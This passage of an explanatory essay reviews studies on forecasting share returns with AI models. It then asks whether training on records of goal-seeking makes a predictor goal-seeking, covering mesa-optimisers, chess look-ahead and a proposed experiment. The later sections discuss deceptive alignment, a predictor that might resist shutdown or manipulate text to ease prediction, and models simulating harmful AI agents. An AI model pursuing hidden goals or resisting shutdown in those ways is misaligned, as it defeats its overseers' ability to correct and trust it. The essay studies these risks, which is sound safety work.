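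With only five days of history, the released Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, so its rankings were consistently the wrong way round. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it predicted recent price moves would continue. That works well for many other series, but daily returns tend to reverse. The released models may also have seen some of the test years during their original training, but they still predicted poorly.

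Training from scratch on financial data helped a lot. A small version of TimesFM trained only on American returns had a Sharpe ratio of 3.61. Adding returns from other countries and data about companies raised this to 7.62, above CatBoost's 6.39. With the company data replaced by the same amount of artificial series unrelated to finance, the model still reached 7.07. The model seems to have benefited from the quantity and variety of the added series as well as from their content.

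Trading costs remove nearly all of these profits. CatBoost's return of 47 percent a year is about 0.19 percent per trading day. When Rahimikia and colleagues deducted 0.2 percent a day, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.39 to −0.47, and the best ratio among the models they trained from scratch was 0.06. When they deducted 0.4 percent, every ratio was negative. When they instead deducted about 0.11 percent for larger companies and 0.21 percent for smaller ones, the best ratio was 0.71.

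These deductions are rough estimates. They apply to every share on every day, including shares the strategy already held, so they can overstate the cost of trading. Short selling can also be expensive or impossible, especially with shares of small companies.

Returns were most predictable for the smallest companies, whose shares are the hardest to trade. For the smallest quarter of companies, CatBoost's R² was 0.59 percent, or 0.004 bits per return, and its Sharpe ratio before costs was 12.69. For the largest quarter, its R² was −0.28 percent and its Sharpe ratio was 0.16. We would expect this if traders remove patterns only where doing so is profitable. Profits also declined towards the end of the test period for every kind of model, perhaps because more traders had found the same patterns. The study doesn't estimate how much of the predictable return was a reward for risk.

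Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin found similarly little predictability in the returns of five large companies. They compared pretrained time-series models with neural networks trained separately on each company, on forecasts up to 20 trading days ahead. The pretrained models did better in eight of ten comparisons. But their improvements over a forecast of zero were tiny, and statistically significant only for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google. Pretraining made it easier to build a competitive forecaster without making returns much more predictable.

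### Forecasting shares with news and prices

A language model can also read the news about a company. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model is given a large American company, a date and a period of 1 to 126 trading days. The model can look up prices, technical indicators and news available by that date, with the news drawn from a collection of about 2.1 million articles. It then forecasts the stock's return over that period.

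A forecast in the wrong direction scores 0. One in the right direction scores up to 100, depending on how closely it matches the size of the move. If the price rises by 5 percent, a forecast of a 3 percent rise scores about 75, and a forecast of a 0.5 percent rise scores about 18.

The researchers trained two open models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, on tasks from 2011 to 2023. They compared these with three leading models and a momentum rule, which predicts that recent price moves will continue. The test had 396 tasks from May 2025 to June 2026. The table also gives scores for the last four months, both for the 130 tasks the researchers selected and for all 412 candidates.

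| Forecaster | Whole test | March–June 2026, selected | March–June 2026, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 54.7 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.4 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 48.0 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| Trained 8B model | 47.0 | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Momentum rule | 42.0 | 42.5 | 28.3 |

The scores of the three leading models fell sharply in the later periods, while momentum stayed near 42. GLM-5.3 averaged about 64 in the first two periods and 28 in the third. A likely explanation is that the models had memorised earlier outcomes. They came out between June and August 2026, so their training text may have covered much of the earlier test period. The two trained models started from Qwen3, which came out just before the test period, and their scores fell by only 2 or 3 points. Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

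The main test includes a task only if the evidence available on the date supported the price move that followed. Selecting tasks partly by their outcome inflates all the scores. Suppose the evidence is worthless and points in the right direction half of the time. If a test keeps only the cases where the evidence was right, a forecaster who always follows it will be right every time. The direction scores of 78 to 82 percent for the best models therefore can't be compared with the 51 percent in Rahimikia and colleagues' study.

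Without the selection, every score in the last period was much lower, and only the trained 30B model beat the momentum rule. Even its score of 35.2 may not mean it could predict direction. On the main test, when this model got the direction right, its forecasts averaged 69.8 for size. A forecaster that did equally well on size but chose the direction by tossing a coin would score 34.9. Guo and colleagues don't report direction separately for the full set of candidates, so the score may come mostly from predicting how far prices move.

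The analysis of the training also suggests that volatility was the easiest part to learn. Better forecasts of the size of price moves account for about 79 percent of the larger model's improvement and 85 percent of the smaller one's. The smaller model's forecasts were typically 14 percent as large as the actual moves before training and 79 percent as large afterwards. Just multiplying the untrained model's forecasts by a fixed factor for each forecast period raised its score from 24.0 to 34.2. Training also taught the model something about individual cases, since the rank correlation between forecast and actual sizes rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

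Small forecasts, which Guo and colleagues count as a weakness of the untrained models, are a weakness only under some scoring methods. When returns are almost unpredictable, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is close to zero. A model that reports its expected return will therefore do badly on a test that rewards guessing the size of the actual move.

News contributed fairly little to the results. Without it, the trained 8B model's score fell from 47.0 to 44.3. The model also gained more from learning to interpret evidence than from learning to find it. Giving the untrained model the evidence the trained one had found raised its score by 8 points, and having the trained model interpret the same evidence added another 13. The study measured neither trading costs nor risk, so it doesn't show that anyone could profit from the forecasts.

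### Predicting the market's valuation

Many news stories report a company announcement and the price change that followed. Suppose an article reports a retailer has cut its profit forecast by a tenth, and then gives the day's fall in its share price. To predict the fall, a model has to estimate how much less the company is now worth. It also has to infer what investors had expected, because a cut of a tenth would raise the price if they had expected a cut of a fifth.

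Market efficiency doesn't limit this kind of prediction, because traders had already read the announcement and moved the price before the reporter wrote the article that the model is predicting. Suppose returns on days with such announcements have a standard deviation of 8 percent, and a model can narrow this to 6 percent by interpreting the news. That saves 0.42 bits per return, more than 140 times as much as a next-day forecast with an R² of 0.4 percent.

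A reporter doesn't need to be good at valuing companies to record their share prices. But an efficient price is a strong forecast produced by thousands of investors and trading programs with money at stake. To predict that price from the news, a model has to reproduce much of their reasoning or find a shortcut to the same answer.

The model also has to reproduce the market's mistakes. Suppose a share trades at 100 dollars during a bubble, and a perfect analyst would value it at 60. A model that predicts 60 for today's close will have a high loss. The model with the lowest loss predicts a price near 100, regardless of what it has computed about the company's real value.

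Knowing the share's real value helps a model predict later prices, but only slightly. If the share falls to 60 over two years, the average decline is about 0.1 percent a day. With a daily volatility of 2 percent, a model that expects this decline saves about 0.002 bits a day. Training on a daily price record therefore pushes a model much harder to match the market than to correct it. If a company history gives only the two prices, two years apart, the model would save the whole amount, about 0.9 bits, when predicting the second price.

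## Whether records of goal-seeking processes push a predictor to become goal-seeking

Share prices come from people who want to make money, so a model may have to reproduce some of their reasoning to predict the prices well. Temperature readings come from physical processes that have no goals. Training on these two kinds of record might therefore have different effects. To predict people who pursue goals, a model might learn to search for ways to reach a goal, and it might then use that ability to pursue goals of its own.

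### What counts as an inner optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that give a low loss. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is an inner optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

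Their definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

Suppose a model reads the score sheet of a chess game and has to predict White's next move. It may represent that White is trying to win, and so predict that White will capture an undefended queen. It may also run a search, following several possible moves a few turns ahead and giving the highest probability to the one that works out best for White. Neither ability means that the model has its own objective. A model with its own objective would choose its outputs for their effects. For example, it might make a bad prediction now because that would make later text easier to predict.

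Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once a model searches, selecting among many options by some criterion, that criterion has become "an objective of sorts". In the chess example, though, the criterion comes from the text. It is White's success on one move and Black's on the next, and it disappears when the game ends and a recipe begins. The worrying case is a model that applies the same criterion whatever the text is about.

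### Tides, goals, moves and proteins

Records differ in how much of the goal-seeking behind them reaches the page.

| Record | Source process | What a good short description needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tide-gauge log | Moon, sun, coast and weather | A sum of regular waves, plus the effect of the weather |
| Final score of a match | Two teams trying to win | How many goals each side tends to score |
| Chess score sheet | Two players choosing every move | The rules, players' habits and perhaps a search |
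| Closing share price | Traders seeking profit | Yesterday's price and the volatility |
| Protein sequence | Mutation and natural selection | Which changes leave the protein working |

The tide gauge is the clearest case without goals. Apart from the weather, the water level is close to

h(t) = h₀ + Σₖ Aₖ cos(ωₖt + φₖ),

where each term is a wave caused by the movements of the moon and sun. In many ports the largest wave repeats every 12.4 hours. A model needs the height and timing of each wave at each port, and nothing in the formula chooses between options.

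Football players make thousands of decisions in a match, but the final score contains very little information about them. Suppose the home side averages 1.5 goals and the visitors 1.1, and goals arrive at random. A predictor that knows only these two averages has an expected loss of about 4.2 bits on the score, and even perfect knowledge of every player's thinking could reduce the loss by no more than that. A chess score sheet, by contrast, contains every decision. If a model with no search has an average loss of 2 bits per move, its total loss over a game of 80 moves, counting each player's turn as one, is 160 bits, which better knowledge of the players' reasoning might reduce.

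Competition can also make the reasoning behind a record nearly useless for predicting it. Traders think hard about prices, but yesterday's price already reflects what they knew and acted on, so it is a good guide to today's. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a predictor that always predicts a draw has zero loss on the results of their games.

Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, but it doesn't plan, so it is goal-seeking only in a loose sense. It still leaves a pattern in proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. If all 20 were equally likely at some position, a predictor's best average loss there would be 4.3 bits. If only five allow the protein to work, and these are equally likely, the loss falls to 2.3 bits. A model can learn this pattern by comparing related proteins, without rerunning evolution.

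### Why a search might be the shortest description

Suppose a text prints the plan of a maze and then records the route that an expert took through it. If the route passes 200 junctions, each with two ways forward, a predictor that gives both ways equal probability has a total loss of 200 bits on the route. Storing the route would avoid that loss but wouldn't help with the next maze. A short program that finds the shortest route works for every maze. If training favours short descriptions that fit the text, it should therefore favour a network that contains something like this program. The same reasoning would apply to other records of goal-seeking, where the short description is the goal plus a search. The short description of a tide gauge's readings is a set of waves, which includes no goal or search.

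The maze comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, which also gives a simple model of when a search is worth learning. It measures optimisation in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of candidate solutions. Training supplies P bits in total, and the network faces N situations that each need a different solution. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of the total, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

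(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, compared with P / N if there is no search. The search is worth building when N is larger than f(x) / x. If a search costs 4,000 bits to build and contributes 20 bits each time, it pays for itself once there are more than 200 situations. Web text contains far more than that.

They offer this as a toy model and also describe pressures in the other direction. A search takes time to run, and developers use much more computation to train a network than to run it each time, so it may be better for training to build good rules of thumb into the network in advance. A language model also has a fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits any search it could run before predicting one.

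The paper also argues, more directly, that people often act as optimisers, so a model that reasons about people probably has to reason about optimisation and could reuse the same machinery to optimise for itself. This argument is entirely theoretical, but it would apply to most text, because people wrote it or appear in it.

### Stockbrokers and hand-axes

Predicting a goal-seeker doesn't always require representing goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), discusses Robert Nozick's thought experiment about Martians who know an immense amount of physics. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles. By following the particles, they can predict the ink marks on the paper tape that gives the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell.

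Dennett distinguishes this physical stance from two shortcuts. The design stance predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time shown on its dial. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But Dennett argues that they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, or another person's voice, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

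No language model could track the particles as the Martians do, so this pattern is much more useful to it than to them. In Dennett's chess example, a typical position has about 30 legal moves, or 4.9 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, which leaves 2.6 bits. A predictor gets most of that reduction by knowing what players want and which moves tend to achieve it. The intentional stance helps much less with some other records. Dennett admits that it is notoriously bad at predicting a trader's exact purchases and sales.

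Dennett's test and the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) would classify some systems differently. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict through the intentional stance has beliefs and desires, so a chess program wants to win whether it searches or follows rules of thumb. By the paper's definition, only the program that searches is an optimiser. A language model that writes like someone with goals could therefore pass Dennett's test for as long as it keeps writing that way, without containing an inner optimiser.

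Predicting a stockbroker's behavior by treating the stockbroker as someone who wants profit doesn't give the predictor a desire for profit. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues against the related idea that a predictor works by becoming like the thing it predicts. He writes that someone who predicts how a flint hand-axe will chip is not mostly a process that behaves like a hand-axe, with a weaker part added to work out which hand-axe to be.

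That is plainly true of flint, which does no computation that a predictor could copy, but it is less clearly true of people. If a chess player found a move by searching, running a similar search may be the most efficient way for a model to find the same move. This is consistent with Kulveit's point that a model can often predict systematic errors by following the steps that produce them. The hand-axe example shows that a predictor needn't resemble its source, but it doesn't rule out a resemblance in other cases.

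A museum's catalogue of hand-axes is also a record of goal-seeking, because each maker wanted a sharp edge. A model could predict most of the listed lengths quite well from each site's average and spread, without reasoning about what the makers wanted.

### Predicting the output of a search

Chess allows a direct test, because a network can learn to predict the results of a program that searches for good moves. The 2019 paper suggested that if a network without a built-in search could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally.

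Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained such networks on 10 million human games. For each legal move in each position, they had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, search for 50 milliseconds and estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of the program 8,864 days. The networks learned to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell in, given only the position and the move. To play, a network evaluated every legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

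The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish, and only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the network's training data. In a tournament between programs, the network rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, a gap at which the weaker player can expect about 9 percent of the points. A network can therefore predict most of what a search finds without running it, but the remaining errors still make it a much weaker player.

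The network had no explicit search, but it might have learned one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for a learned search in a similar network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines this network with an explicit search, but the researchers studied the network alone. It takes in a position and assigns a probability to each move. It has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could examine the information stored at each square.

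They chose 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In each puzzle, they replaced the activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered position. This had an unusually large effect on the square where the player would move a piece two turns later. In one layer, replacing that square's activations typically lowered the log odds of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 percent. The most important of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect.

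They also found a part of the network that carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92 percent accuracy. These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in such puzzles, though Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position.

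A search has to compare options, so looking ahead along one line of play does not count as one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of comparison. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, though those of the seventh were faint. The results depended strongly on the type of position, so the network seems to have several specialised mechanisms rather than a general search program that treats all positions alike.

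Leela's network also learned by predicting a search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), its training target for each position was how often a tree search had visited each move. Both chess projects therefore trained a network on the results of an optimiser, and researchers found something like part of an optimiser in the one network they looked inside. That supports the argument from short descriptions. However, the training data were unusually favourable because an engine had searched every position. A human score sheet contains only one move per position, and some of those moves are blunders.

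Sandmann and colleagues also found that the internal look-ahead often didn't determine the network's answer. They worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but later layers shifted the output towards safer moves, and the right move was usually a sacrifice. Weakening this shift recovered 71.7 percent of the solutions.

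The same network also estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the failed puzzles, it estimated a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it preferred. If it were choosing moves by this estimate, it would have chosen differently. Finding a search inside a predictor is therefore weaker evidence of an objective than Hubinger's remark on the podcast suggests.

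### Search in language models

A language model can learn chess from text that includes game records. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained on text and then trained to follow instructions, by giving it the moves of each game so far. It solved 66.5 percent of the chess puzzles in the test and had a rating of 1755 against other programs. We can't tell from these results whether it looked ahead or recognised familiar patterns.

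A transformer with few layers may still be able to search several steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a way for a transformer with k layers to look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps when searching a set of linked points. Six layers would allow 9 steps, and ten layers 129. The paper proves that training can find this method, but only from carefully chosen worked examples, and ordinary training text isn't selected that way.

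There is some evidence that a real language model plans a short distance ahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an analysis that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, produced its outputs. The analysis found signs that the model considered alternatives for a later part of a line before writing the line. This is evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead, but a line of text is very short.

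Models can also write out a search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the possible moves that models considered in their written reasoning about the game four-in-a-row. The models' planning was short-sighted, whereas human experts' skill comes mainly from searching more deeply.

Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model found its move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. On one board with six empty squares, its reasoning mentioned only one of them but still ended in the best possible move. A search from the board it described could have found that move only by luck. The researchers think the model was responding to features of the prompt.

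### Searches for things without goals

Predicting a process that has no goal can also require a search, although the argument assumes it requires only a model of the process's dynamics. In Finzi and colleagues' experiment with hidden bits, the program that generated the data had no goal, yet the computation needed to learn to predict the data grew as if the network were testing every combination of those bits. Similarly, a model that reads an odd run of temperatures may have to try several explanations, such as a cold front, a faulty thermometer or a recording error, and keep the one that fits best.

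This kind of search is over possible explanations of the text, and its objective is a good fit. It would satisfy the 2019 definition if the network explicitly represented that objective. The search alone seems unlikely to make a model try to change anything in the world.

A model with limited computation also has to use it where it reduces the loss most. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) mentions this as a separate requirement for a safe predictor, which must manage its internal resources correctly. Choosing what to compute is again a choice among options, but the need for it comes from how hard the record is to predict, so a record of a turbulent river, which has no goals, could require as much of it as a record of a chess tournament.

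Some inert processes produce the same text as a goal-seeker. If water enters the maze and spreads along every passage at the same speed, it reaches the exit first along the shortest route. A log of the routes by which the water first reached the exit would be identical to a log of expert walkers' routes, so training on either would produce the same network. A source's goals can affect a predictor only through patterns in the text. The formula for when a search is worthwhile includes how varied the situations are and how hard a search is to build, but not the source's goals.

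On average, goal-seeking sources may still produce more text that a search would help to predict. People adapt what they do to new circumstances, which creates the variety that makes a search more useful under the formula. But some records, such as a match score or a share price, can be exceptions.

### Agents in the text and the model that predicts them

A model may represent many agents without being an agent itself. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and of other people mentioned in it, and use them to predict what comes next. He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each listing ten statements by a single unnamed author. A third of these authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where they conflicted.

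Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles. After the network had processed five tokens of a new article, he could use a simple formula to identify the type of author from its activations with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the activations to the average for the first type, 89 percent of the statements the network produced fitted that type's beliefs. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since it could continue an article by any of the authors. Andreas concludes that such a model is not itself an agent, though it is easy to make it act like one.

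His account of how text is produced begins with an author's beliefs and desires, though he notes that this is a simplification because automated processes without intentions also produce text. Most records also fall partly outside this account. An observer's desires explain why a weather log exists, but they don't help to predict a reading of 12.4. In a match report, the players' desires matter most, and the model has to infer them from the reporter's words.

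In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a language model to a law of physics, which governs both people and rocks without having the people's goals. Similarly, a model can simulate characters with opposite goals in a single scene. Janus argues that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective, as competently as its own abilities allow, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A better predictor is also better at predicting incompetent agents and processes without goals, such as the weather.

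In the essay, janus argues that many predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, concern the structure of reality rather than any agent's action, and that they push a model to improve its picture of the world "orthogonally to agentic objectives". Janus also points out that the agents in training text have incompatible goals and often pursue them badly, so no single goal would summarise the text well.

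Janus argues that the model doesn't have even the goal of predicting text, because an agent with that goal would try to make text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. In pretraining, the next context contains the actual token whatever the model guessed, so training never scores a guess by its consequences and doesn't reward such behaviour. This argument doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that current assistants also go through, which does score consequences.

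### Why prediction may be an easier objective to instil

In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues are more worried than janus, but they agree that pretraining is a comparatively safe starting point, mainly because its objective is simple. A good predictor needs a detailed model of the world anyway. Given that model, "predict the next token" takes very little extra description, while "do what people would want" takes a great deal.

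In deceptive alignment, a model has a goal other than the intended one and performs well in training only because doing so serves that goal. If the intended objective is complicated, training may more easily find a model with a simple goal of its own. Prediction, however, is about as simple an objective as any rival.

The reporting channel complicates this because a predictor has to represent the camera as well as the world, which takes further description. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting data as simply as possible. An hourly log from one thermometer comes close to this, but the web is very far from it because it mixes records with fiction, advertising and arguments.

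Pretraining also scores each token separately, so it doesn't directly train a model to plan for the distant future. But people do care about the distant future, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a model that predicts people well to contain the machinery for long-term planning, even if it uses that machinery only for prediction. Further training could then put the machinery to another use, which they think is especially likely with reinforcement learning. For the same reason, they reject the idea that a very capable language model could be just a loose collection of rules of thumb. The chess networks only partly support this view, since they contained both rules of thumb and look-ahead, and the rules of thumb sometimes overrode the look-ahead.

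Predicted agents can be dangerous even if the predictor has no goals. Hubinger and colleagues say that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. They worry most about a model that predicts the output of another AI system with harmful aims, perhaps without the model's users noticing. That was fairly unlikely when they wrote. Today other models generate a large part of some training sets, and logs of AI agents at work are a new kind of record of goal-seeking.

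### Training on the action or on the reply

None of the experiments described here compares networks trained on goal-seeking and inert sources under otherwise equal conditions. The networks trained on chess, a goal-seeking source, have no matching network trained on an inert one such as planetary orbits or hidden weather-like states. The networks in these studies also differ in size, design and amount of training data, so comparing them would show little about the effect of goals.

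Researchers could make the comparison using logs of AI agents. The data for Qwen-AgentWorld separate each action by an agent from the reply of the software it was using. Researchers could train two identical networks on the same logs, scoring one only on the actions and the other only on the replies. The actions come from a system with a task to complete, while most of the replies come from programs that simply respond. The logs would need to have about the same amount of reducible loss in both parts. Otherwise, one network might learn more search just because its part was harder to predict.

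They could then look for internal search in both networks, as Jenner and colleagues did, and give both the same reinforcement learning on new tasks. The network trained on actions would have a head start because it would already have learned what sensible commands look like, so faster learning alone would not show that it had become more goal-seeking. A better sign would be that it kept pursuing a goal from those tasks when the text no longer called for one, and did so more than the network trained on replies.
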